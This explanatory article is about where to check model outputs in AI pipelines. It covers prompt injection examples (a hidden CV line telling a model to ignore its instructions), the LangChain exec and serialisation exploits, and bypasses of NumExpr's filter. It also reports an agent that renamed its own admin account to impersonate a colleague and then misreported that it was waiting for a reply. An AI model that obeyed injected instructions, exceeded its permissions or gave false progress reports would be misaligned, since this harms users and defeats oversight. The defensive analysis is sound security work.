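# Where to check model outputs in multi-stage AI pipelines

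## What there is to check when one stage acts on another's output

Many AI systems pass a language model's output to another model, an ordinary program or an outside service, which then acts on it. Such a chain is called a pipeline. Its components are stages, and the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input is a handoff. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can sometimes steer what they write, so the people who build a pipeline have to decide which stage should check a model's output before anything acts on it. They also have to decide who writes the check, and companies that supply different stages may disagree about this.

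Suppose a shop automates its refunds, and a customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken. One model extracts the order number and the complaint from the email. A second model drafts a refund request from those details, and a payment program carries it out. No employee looks at anything between the email and the payment.

The second model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. The relevant text here is a tool call, a structured request for a program to carry out a named action with given arguments. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the usual process. The developer defines a tool and supplies a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields a request must have and their types. The model returns the tool's name and arguments, and the developer's program runs the call, although some tools, such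 as web search, run on the provider's servers instead. For refunds, the schema might require an order number, a positive amount and a destination account. Anthropic compares the arrangement to any other typed interface, which accepts only data matching an agreed schema, except that a language model decides which function to call.

### Four questions about one refund

Suppose the draft asks the payment program to send £90 to a certain account for order 4417. The easiest check is whether the draft is well formed, meaning that all the fields are there, the amount is numeric and the order number has the right number of digits. Ordinary code can check this fully without any information about the order.

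It is harder to check whether the draft is true. A request for £900 satisfies the schema as well as one for £90, so checking what the customer paid requires a source outside the request, such as the shop's sales records. Models also catch this kind of error less often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers put faults into the tools that AI agents were using. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Even a flawless checker tests only what it was set up to test. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formal checker can settle whether a proof satisfies its specification, but not whether the solver read an ambiguous question as its author meant it.

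A draft can be well formed and true and still be unsafe for the program that will interpret it. Say the request includes a free-text note from the customer, and the shop's refund system shows that note on a web page for staff. If the note contains code, the browser may run it. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, lists this among the risks of language model applications. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as passing model output to other components without sufficiently validating and cleaning it, and distinguishes this from overreliance, which concerns accuracy. Whether an output is safe depends on the stage that receives it, since a string that does nothing in a spreadsheet cell may be a command in a database query.

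The last thing to check is whether someone entitled to request the action did request it. The main worry is prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that an outsider planted in its input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. David C explains that this is harder to stop than SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the user's text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between instructions and other text,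 because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

If the kettle email contains a hidden line asking for the refund to go to a stranger's account, the resulting tool call may have every field in place, a real order number, the correct sum and no dangerous characters. Only checking whether the call was authorised will expose the problem. This kind of failure can also happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming an account is a valid operation in that software, but the task did not permit it.

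### Where a check can run, and who has to build it

The earliest check can run while the first model is still generating its output. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. The interface between two stages can then validate the finished output against a schema. The receiving stage can run its own checks before it acts, for instance to refuse any value or destination that is not on an allowlist. A reviewing model can also read the output and approve, reject or correct it. The table shows what each check could establish in principle.

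| Where the check runs | Well formed? | True? | Safe for the interpreter? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | Yes, for any format a grammar can express | No | In part, by excluding risky characters or values | No |
| At the interface | Yes | Only crude limits, such as a maximum amount | In part, if the schema reflects how the receiver uses each field | Only if the handoff carries a record of who asked |
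| In the receiving stage | Yes | Yes, where it has records to compare with | Yes | Yes, where it has the requester's identity and the rules |
| In a reviewing model | Usually, though a parser is more dependable | Sometimes, given evidence of its own | It can spot familiar dangers, without a guarantee | It can judge what looks legitimate, and an injection may fool it too |

The receiving stage is a good place to check because it is the only one that has both the final request and, often, the records to test it against. Without those records it can catch less. A payment program that can't see the shop's orders, for example, can do little about a false claim that a kettle broke. Wang and colleagues also warn that a check goes stale unless its designers tie it to the exact version it examined. If a reviewing model approves £90 and a later stage changes the amount, the approval doesn't cover the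 new request.

This leaves open who must do the work. Constrained decoding runs on the model provider's machines, but the shop's developer has to write the schema it enforces. The payment company could compare every refund with the original charge for all its merchants, or it could tell merchants in its documentation to do so. In the second case, a refund is checked only if the merchant reads the instruction and follows it. Two parties can each assume the other has done the checking, a problem that computer networks had long before language models.

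### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is the classic treatment of where to put such a function. It argues that some functions need knowledge that only the application at the ends of a communication system has. The communication system therefore cannot provide these functions completely, although providing a partial version may improve performance.

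Their main example is moving a file from computer A to computer B without damage. A transfer program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the communication software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets. Software on B unpacks them and hands the data to the other half of the transfer program, which writes it to B's disk. Saltzer and colleagues list five threats:

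1. The disk at A may return wrong data.
2. Software on either machine may make a mistake while copying.
3. A processor or memory may suffer a passing fault.
4. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets.
5. Either computer may crash halfway.

Reinforcing every step would require, among other things, that all the software involved be correct, including software that the author of the transfer program didn't write. The alternative is to store the file with a checksum, a short value computed from its contents. After the transfer, B reads the new copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the stored one. If they match, the transfer is complete, and otherwise the program starts again. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the fourth threat, so this final comparison would still be necessary. With the comparison in place, a more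 reliable network only reduces how often the program has to retry.

Making retries less frequent can still be worth the extra work. If a network drops one message in a hundred, the chance that a file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length, so a program that checks a long file only at the end will spend most of its time starting over.

An incident at M.I.T. shows what happens without the final check. Gateways joined several local networks, and a checksum protected each packet on every hop between them. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data between its own buffers, where no checksum applied. Programmers who knew about the hop checksums had assumed the network was reliable. Some operating system source files passed through the faulty gateway repeatedly, and their owners ended up comparing them by hand with old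 printed listings.

For the refund pipeline, the argument supports checking close to the payment, against the shop's own records, even if the earlier stages validated their output carefully. It is also a reason not to treat an acknowledgement as proof of the outcome. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered, but this was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message. Similarly, a reply that the refund request was valid doesn't show that the right person got the right amount.

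The analogy with file transfer has limits. A checksum compares a copy with an original, but a refund request written by a model has no original. Somebody must infer what it should contain from an email and an order record. A file transfer can also be restarted with little harm, while a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. Saltzer and colleagues call the end-to-end argument a guideline and say that designers must take care in identifying the ends. In a live phone call, the network should let damaged packets through because the listener can ask for a sentence again. Accuracy in transit matters more for a recorded message, where the listener can't ask. A bank's audit is another kind of endpoint. It catches both a withdrawal from the wrong account and a fault in the underlying database, but only after the event. An action that nobody can reverse therefore needs its decisive check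 beforehand, with an audit as backup.

### The confused deputy

Even at the endpoint, the request alone may not provide enough information to check authorisation. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing data was lost.

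Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to it. Banning the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the ban would need updating whenever one was added. He attributed the trouble to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, without being able to specify which it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

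The payment program is in the same position as the compiler: it can spend the shop's money, and it receives requests that mix the shop's wishes with the customer's words. David C argues that language models make this worse, calling them "inherently confusable" deputies because nobody can fully fix the confusion inside the model. He recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the shop would let a stranger do, perhaps opening a refund case for someone else to approve. To apply the rule at the payment stage, the pipeline has to keep provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what has handled it since.

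### Long chains and second checks

The usual argument for checking early is that the chance of error compounds across stages. If ten stages are each right 95% of the time, their failures are independent, and nothing corrects a mistake along the way, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For twenty stages, it is about 36%.

Real systems follow this rule only loosely. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a similar rule roughly fitted test results from METR, a research organisation that times AI agents against people. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, so doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. Ord left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a large departure from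 the rule when 19 models carried out chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks on simulated web services. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did, leaving aside two families of chains with many tasks that no model passed. The paper attributes the gap partly to failures clustering, because a model that copes with the early parts of a given environment tends to cope with the later parts. It also attributes part of the gap to the scoring, because the grader did not re-examine every intermediate step.

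Correction matters even more than clustering. In a model by Wang and colleagues that uses invented numbers, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Raising the chance of recovery from zero to 25% per step increases the share of 100-step runs that avoid irreversible failure from about 10% to about 60%. Their evidence from actual runs suggests that agents miss many chances to recover. They had instances of Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents recover.

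The ten-stage chain can also show how much early checks help. Suppose each check catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, and the pipeline redoes whatever a check rejects. With a single check after the tenth stage, about 94% of accepted results are right, and each accepted result takes almost 16 stage runs on average. With a check after every stage, those figures are about 95% and 10.5 runs. Nearly all the gain is saved work, much as one would expect from the end-to-end argument. Even this comparison favours early checks, because it assumes they recognise errors as well as the final check does. In 77% of the failures that Wan and colleagues counted on their 20-subtask chains, the agent had put the simulated service into the correct state and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. A check on the state alone would have passed all of these, although nearly all came from two of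 the nine test environments.

Adding a second check often relies on a similar assumption. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad refunds will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. In general, the joint miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the cases the first missed. Out of 1,000 bad refunds, the first check lets 100 through. If the second misses a tenth of those, the shop pays 10. If those 100 are the difficult cases and the second check misses half, the shop pays 50. If both checks rely on the same forged photograph, it may pay all 100.

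Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, a decision rule for launching an anti-missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Even the worst program failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Several students had made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles where the limited precision of the arithmetic required comparing the angles themselves. The experiment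 covered one small application, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would carry over to other programs.

Language models can share errors too, particularly copies of the same model, so a reviewing model is most useful when it reads evidence that the first model did not use. Wang and colleagues cite a study of automated monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

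## LangChain: model output run as code and reloaded as trusted data

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Its ready-made components, called chains, put a user's request into a prompt, send the prompt to a model and use the reply to call another program or service. In early 2023 several people reported that one chain would run any code a user could get the model to write. In December 2025 LangChain's developers disclosed that the core of the library could treat data from a model's response as one of LangChain's own objects. CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaws as CVE-2023-29374 and CVE-2025-68664.

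### A calculator that ran any program

The chain in the 2023 case, LLMMathChain, answered math questions posed in ordinary language. If a user asked for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, the model wrote a short Python program to compute it. The chain ran the program with `exec`, Python's built-in function for executing code, and returned the result.

Security staff at the chipmaker NVIDIA, who were among those to find the flaw, explain it in *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*. The design assumed that the prompt would keep the model to mathematics, which they call naive. A user could tell the model to repeat a piece of code exactly, and the model would comply and the chain would run the code. In NVIDIA's demonstration, this displayed the contents of a file on the machine, and almost any other Python program would have worked too. `exec` doesn't check whether code is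 safe to run, so the calling program has to, but this one relied on the prompt. A format check would not have helped, because the attacker's code was valid Python.

GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection* (2023) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists every version up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA says the flaw was fixed in version 0.0.141, while Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, says 0.0.142. LangChain received the first public report on 30 January 2023 and two more in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had still not dealt with the problem.

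LangChain's remedy was to pass the model's output to NumExpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions such as `3*a+4*b`. This approach relies on a restricted interpreter. If the interpreter accepts only numbers, operators and a few functions such as sine, no expression in its language can open a file. An attacker who controls the model can still make it return a wrong answer, or perhaps an expression that takes very long to compute, but can't access the server's files. The pipeline doesn't need to work out what the user intended for this protection to work.

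NumExpr turned out to be much less restricted than this, so the replacement had moved the original problem into another project's library. In July 2023 a user called corgeman (2023), in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input*, pointed out that NumExpr's `evaluate` function passed its input to `eval`, another built-in Python function, which lets an expression reach the rest of the language. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* traces a new LangChain vulnerability to `evaluate`, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) it let a remote attacker run arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245.

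When NumExpr's maintainer, Robert McLeod, announced version 2.8.5, he said he had added a filter that refused expressions containing double underscores, colons or semicolons, and nearly all access to the attributes of Python objects. On 7 August a user showed that expressions could get past the ban on attributes by using certain Unicode letters, which Python converts to ordinary ones. The user suggested replacing the list of forbidden characters with an allowlist of the two harmless attributes. The filter also blocked legitimate expressions, including those with numbers in scientific notation such as 4.0e-9.

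A third user wrote a parser to run before NumExpr that accepted only numbers, variable names, and listed operators and functions. Its first version also rejected 4.0e-9, and he corrected it. Both approaches had gaps, but a gap in an allowlist usually blocks valid input, which users then report, while a gap in a list of forbidden patterns may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

Participants in the discussion that corgeman started also debated who should have built the check. McLeod had meant NumExpr to speed up calculations on large arrays, and he wrote that he had repeatedly discouraged people from using it to parse user input. One participant thought the real vulnerability was LangChain's, since NumExpr exposed only what Python itself exposes. This seems right about responsibility, because LangChain's developers, not NumExpr's, knew that the expressions came from a model working on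 a stranger's text. But users of both libraries were exposed until the vulnerability was fixed. McLeod wrote a filter for a use he had never intended, and left it on by default so that people who didn't know their software contained NumExpr would notice.

NVIDIA's testers have since reported that running model output through `exec` or `eval` without enough isolation is one of the most serious problems they keep finding. NVIDIA recommends identifying the intended action from the model's response, then mapping it to a fixed set of permitted functions. If an application must run model-written code, it should do so in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system.

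### A marker taken as proof of origin

The 2025 flaw concerned serialisation, which turns a program's working data into text or bytes that it can store or send. A running program may hold a chat message as an object, which is a bundle of data belonging to a class. The class is the code that defines how such objects behave. To save the message, the program writes out its data and the name of its class. Deserialisation reverses this process. A loader reads the name, finds the class and builds a new object from the saved data. Building an object runs code, so anyone who controls the saved text has some control over what the program does.

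LangChain saves its objects as JSON, a text format made of named entries. It marks a dictionary, Python's term for a group of named entries, as one of its own objects by including an entry named `lc`. But messages also have free-form fields for extra data that comes with a model's response, and these fields can hold any dictionary. If an attacker got a dictionary with an `lc` entry into one of them, the saved text looked the same as a genuine object's.

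The usual protection is escaping, which means altering ordinary data that resembles a special marker so that the program reading it doesn't mistake it for one. LangChain's saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not escape these dictionaries. The loading functions, `load()` and `loads()`, treated any dictionary with the marker as an object LangChain had created, even though other data could contain the same entry. Digitally signing the saved file would not have helped, because LangChain itself had written the file, including the planted dictionary.

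A researcher at the security company Cyata (2025) found the flaw in LangChain's saving code after a long search through the loading code, where deserialisation bugs normally turn up. He describes it as an "absence of code" that had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw.

The project's advisory, GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), describes two main consequences. First, by default, the loader could fill in passwords and keys from environment variables, where servers often keep them, so an attacker could plant a dictionary that named a variable and the loader would insert its value. The loader was a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, because it had permission to read the secrets but an outsider chose which ones it read. Second, an attacker could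 make the loader build objects from LangChain's trusted packages with arguments the attacker chose. Most of these objects do nothing dangerous when built, but Cyata found one that immediately sent a network request to an address given in the data, and the request could include a secret. The researcher found no way to run arbitrary code through loading alone.

Many developers would not have known that their application reloaded saved data, because some LangChain features did so internally. The GitHub advisory lists twelve affected uses, including message history, caches and two functions for streaming a model's output. According to the advisory, the most common route of attack is through free-form response fields, which attackers can reach by prompt injection.

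The flaw affected versions of the `langchain-core` package before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. The advisory rates it critical, with a score that works out to 9.3. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, later entered an assessment that works out to 8.2. The scores differ only because the advisory counts the harm as extending beyond the vulnerable software's security boundary and NVD does not.

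### What the repair changed

The patch made the saving functions wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains an `lc` entry. The loader removes the wrapper and returns plain data without building an object, so the `lc` marker now distinguishes saved objects from ordinary data, as intended.

LangChain also limited the damage from anything that still got through. The loader used to accept classes from a set of trusted packages. It now accepts only individual classes on an allowlist, by default those in LangChain's core, and a developer can supply a shorter list. The patch also turned off the automatic reading of secrets and blocked a template format that can execute Python. LangChain's *load*, the documentation for these functions, cautions that the allowlist does not sandbox the classes on it. If building a permitted object sends a network request, the request still goes out.

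A further advisory followed on 8 May 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.2 and lists the fixed versions as 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. Some older functions inside LangChain were still calling the loader with its broadest allowlist, and a gap in the escaping let certain planted dictionaries through. Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* reproduces the details. An attacker could poison a chat history so that their text came back as a message from the assistant or the system. An application that reloads messages has to permit the chat message class, which is harmless in itself, so even a short allowlist would miss this attack. The message is dangerous because its origin is false, and only correct escaping or some other reliable record of provenance can expose that.

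Applications with a typed interface that reduced each incoming request to a plain string before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed to the 2026 flaw, because this removed the nested dictionaries that the attack needed. The interface would have helped less against the 2025 flaw, where the dictionary could arrive later, in the model's response.

LangChain said it would deprecate three of the older functions, and it has since become more cautious about the allowlist. The documentation had called the default list safe for simple data such as messages and documents. A later edition of LangChain's *load* labels the default unsafe for saved data from untrusted sources, which developers should treat as "executable configuration". Saved model settings, for example, may include the address where the application will send its requests. Developers who can't avoid loading untrusted data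 should permit only message classes. This leaves the choice to whoever calls the loader, which is reasonable if the caller knows where the data came from, but in the 2025 flaw the caller was often LangChain itself.

### OWASP's advice applied to both flaws

Both flaws fall under improper output handling, LLM05 in OWASP's 2025 list. Because a prompt can control what a model writes, OWASP compares passing the output on unchecked to giving users indirect access to the systems behind the model. With LLMMathChain, anyone who could ask a question could, in effect, run Python on the server. OWASP distinguishes this problem from overreliance, such as a shop publishing a wrong total from the calculator. The attack didn't depend on that kind of error, because the model accurately copied the code the attacker had asked for.

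OWASP recommends seven measures, most of them for the developer of the receiving stage and none for the model's provider. The developer should treat the model like any other user and validate its responses before they reach backend functions, use parameterised queries for databases, and encode output for the program that will read it. Websites should also set a content security policy, which restricts what a browser may load or run on their pages. The other measures are to follow OWASP's general security standard and to log and monitor outputs.

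Encoding means rewriting characters so that an interpreter displays or stores them without acting on them. In HTML, `<` opens a piece of markup, so the application replaces it with a code that the browser displays as an ordinary `<`. That replacement wouldn't help in a database query, where the dangerous character may be a quotation mark. A model can't encode its text correctly without information about where the text will be used, which is a good reason to do the encoding at a stage that has that information.

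This would not have fixed LLMMathChain. OWASP's first example of the vulnerability is model output passed straight into a function such as `exec`, but the chain worked by running the output as Python code. If the developer had encoded the output as plain text, the chain would have returned the program's text instead of an answer. Validation would have meant deciding which Python programs were safe, and McLeod's filter shows how difficult that is even for arithmetic. A properly restricted interpreter removes the need to decide, but the seven measures include neither such an interpreter nor a sandbox. NVIDIA's advice is more useful here.

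Encoding was the right remedy for the 2025 flaw, because escaping the `lc` entry is a form of encoding for the loader. The saving function had to do the escaping, because a planted dictionary and a genuine object already looked alike by the time they reached the loader. This required knowing how the loader treats `lc`, and an application developer who had never heard of the marker could not have supplied that knowledge.

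LangChain's developers did have that knowledge, since they maintained both functions. But OWASP's entry describes output going to other components and systems, and its examples are mostly browsers, databases, command shells and emails. A developer who listed every such destination could easily have left out a save and reload inside one library. OWASP's separate list for AI agents is closer to this case. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05*, it includes unsafe deserialisation among the ways generated output can lead to code execution.

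Improper output handling has meanwhile dropped down OWASP's main list. It was second in an earlier edition, as *LLM02*, and fifth in 2025. SC Media reports that it is last of the ten in the new edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August.

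## Structured output features: a check inside the generating model

LangChain's repairs went into ordinary code that processed a model's output after the model had written it. Constrained decoding works while the model is writing and prevents most badly formatted output. The major model providers offer it under names such as "structured outputs". Developers use it for tool calls and for turning documents such as invoices into database records.

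### From a schema to blocked tokens

Before writing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, either by sampling from them or by always taking the most likely one. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the software picks.

The process starts with a schema that the developer has written. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, followed it through SGLang, an open-source program for running models:

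1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are acceptable. In SGLang the grammar takes the form of a finite-state machine, which keeps track of the current position in the output and lists the tokens that may come next.
2. At each step, the software looks up the current position. At the start of a JSON object, for example, only an opening brace may come next.
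3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token as usual.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for each token's new probability. Let p(t) be the model's own probability for token t, and let Z be the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The new probability is p(t) / Z if t is allowed and zero if it isn't.

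Suppose a model in the refund pipeline must choose how to handle an email, and each option is a single token. It assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "no tool", 0.20 to "refund" and 0.10 to "look up". If the schema lists all three, Z is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. If the developer left out "no tool", Z is 0.30, so "refund" rises to 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, and "look up" to 0.33. "Refund" is still twice as likely as "look up", but the pipeline now requests a refund two times in three instead of one time in five. Each of those requests is valid, and the receiving stage can't detect that the model's first choice was unavailable.

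Longer outputs add a second distortion. The software checks whether the next token could still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one from there. Suppose the refund schema has a field for the reason, which must be "damaged in transit" or "other", and the customer admits to dropping the kettle. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to starting the field with "damaged" and 0.10 to "other". After "damaged", it would write "by customer" 99% of the time and "in transit" 1% of the time. Both first words are allowed, so the first step changes nothing. At the second step only "in transit" is allowed, so its probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The pipeline therefore records damage in transit 90% of the time, even though the unconstrained model was about eleven times as likely to write "other" (0.10 against 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009).

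A decoder that kept the model's relative preferences between complete answers would write "other" 92% of the time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that doing this sampling exactly is intractable. Researchers have proposed several approximations, but the usual software blocks tokens one step at a time.

### What the providers guarantee

The demand came from programs that can't recover from a missing bracket. Outlines, an open-source tool from 2023, and XGrammar, from 2024, brought constrained decoding to people who run models themselves. By February 2026 the three largest American providers had it too. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, describe OpenAI's Structured Outputs, Google's response schema and Anthropic's JSON outputs. With each, the developer submits the schema as a separate setting, and the provider compiles it into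 a grammar and enforces it on its own machines. (Schemas can also cover the data that a tool returns, as in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.)

The providers guarantee that the output will be valid JSON and match the schema, but not that the values will be right. Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. Anthropic rejects recursive schemas, in which an object can contain objects of its own kind, and any schema above a complexity limit. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

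For simple schemas, the guarantee is useful and adds little time. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 tasks. Constraints raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. They also corrected some values. Two models had been writing prices from a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and with the constraint they wrote correct numbers. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema, and slowed generation by less than 4% on some models and not at all on others. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured a slowdown of between 1.05 and 1.27 times with another serving program.

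Ferguson and colleagues tested harder schemas by asking six models from the three providers to extract the contents of 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, CVs and company filings, in a set format. When the schema was written into the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output, compared with only 77 in the providers' structured modes. All three providers rejected the CV schema in structured mode, although the models had produced valid output for it in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt. No model produced a valid result in either mode for the company filings, which had a schema of 369 fields and needed about 24,000 tokens of output.

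Some results improved despite the overall drop. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6.2% in prompt mode to 51.0% in structured mode. Its failures in prompt mode had all been empty replies. GPT-5's share on loan agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar competes with the model's attention to the document. That remains a guess, and the blocking takes place outside the model, after it has computed its scores.

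A rejected schema is a fairly harmless failure for a pipeline, because the developer finds out immediately and nothing reaches the next stage.

### Valid records with wrong values

A wrong value in a valid record is harder to notice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 5,324 records, each with a question to answer and a schema to fill in. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned and other PDF pages, and recorded meetings. The models received all of them as text, so the scores do not depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

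| Source | Records | Best share of exactly correct values | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| Images, as extracted text | 209 | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B |
| Audio, as transcripts | 115 | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash |

On the text records, the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched it on all but a few records but got every value right in fewer than half. Compliance was lower on the other two sources, though most models still matched the schema at least 80% of the time on the transcripts. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". Both answers fit the schema, so only a comparison with the transcript could reveal the mistake.

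The strict scoring gave no credit for "United States" where the expected answer was "American", or for correct items in the wrong order. Some of the recorded errors would do no harm in practice. But the best score on the transcripts was only 46.4% even under a softer measure that gave credit for shared words, so strictness can't account for most of the shortfall there.

Singh and colleagues put the schema in the prompt and switched off the models' reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. Their main figures therefore show how models perform when a format is requested but not enforced, with little or no reasoning. Scores might be higher with reasoning or with newer models. They also repeated the transcript test on three models with enforcement turned on. The share of exactly correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Compliance with the schema rose for two Gemini models but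 fell for GPT-5.4, from 86.9% to 80.8%, and none of the three reached 100%. One possible reason is that the benchmark cut outputs off at 2,048 tokens, which makes any unfinished JSON object invalid.

Tool calls have the same weakness. Verma tested three open-weight models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which a program compares the function and arguments in each call with the expected ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote every call in a valid format, and enforcing a schema left their scores for correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points, to 100%, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points, to 57.5%. That second gain probably came from calls that were already correct but that the parser couldn't read.

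Enforcement also cannot supply an action that the model has left out. One of Chavan's tasks was to search the web and then email the results. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. A schema that required two calls would have forced the model to write a second one, but could not have ensured that it made sense. Llama-3.2-1B did write both calls under XGrammar on the same task, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

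Enforcing a format sometimes makes the values less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry matched the schema, whether Ray only asked for the format in the prompt or used software to enforce it. But 91.5% of the entries were right with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% under enforcement. Nearly all the extra mistakes were wrong durations. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which any calendar would accept. The effect depended on the model. In Ray's other tests, SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under enforcement because it had been so poor at writing JSON unaided.

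### Fewer refusals, even with refusal on the list

A model that chooses tools also has to recognise when none of them fits. If a customer only wants to know how to descale a kettle, the refund pipeline should do nothing. As the first worked example showed, leaving "no tool" out of the schema produces unwanted refunds. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) asked what happens when the schema includes that option. (This is a different Lee from the first author of *The Format Tax*.)

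Lee took 200 requests from MetaTool, a public benchmark, and used each one twice, once with ten candidate tools that included a suitable one and once with ten that excluded it. Lee always instructed the models to answer "None" if no tool fitted. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean under three conditions. In the first, they wrote freely, up to 256 tokens. In the second, they wrote freely until the software stopped them at the end of the first line. In the third, a grammar restricted them to one line containing only a tool's name or "None".

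A grammar determines which tokens a model may write and where it must stop. The middle condition separates these two effects, which a before-and-after comparison would combine. The table gives the total change from free writing to the full constraint, in percentage points.

| Model and language | Correct refusals | Correct tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
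| 1.7B, English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
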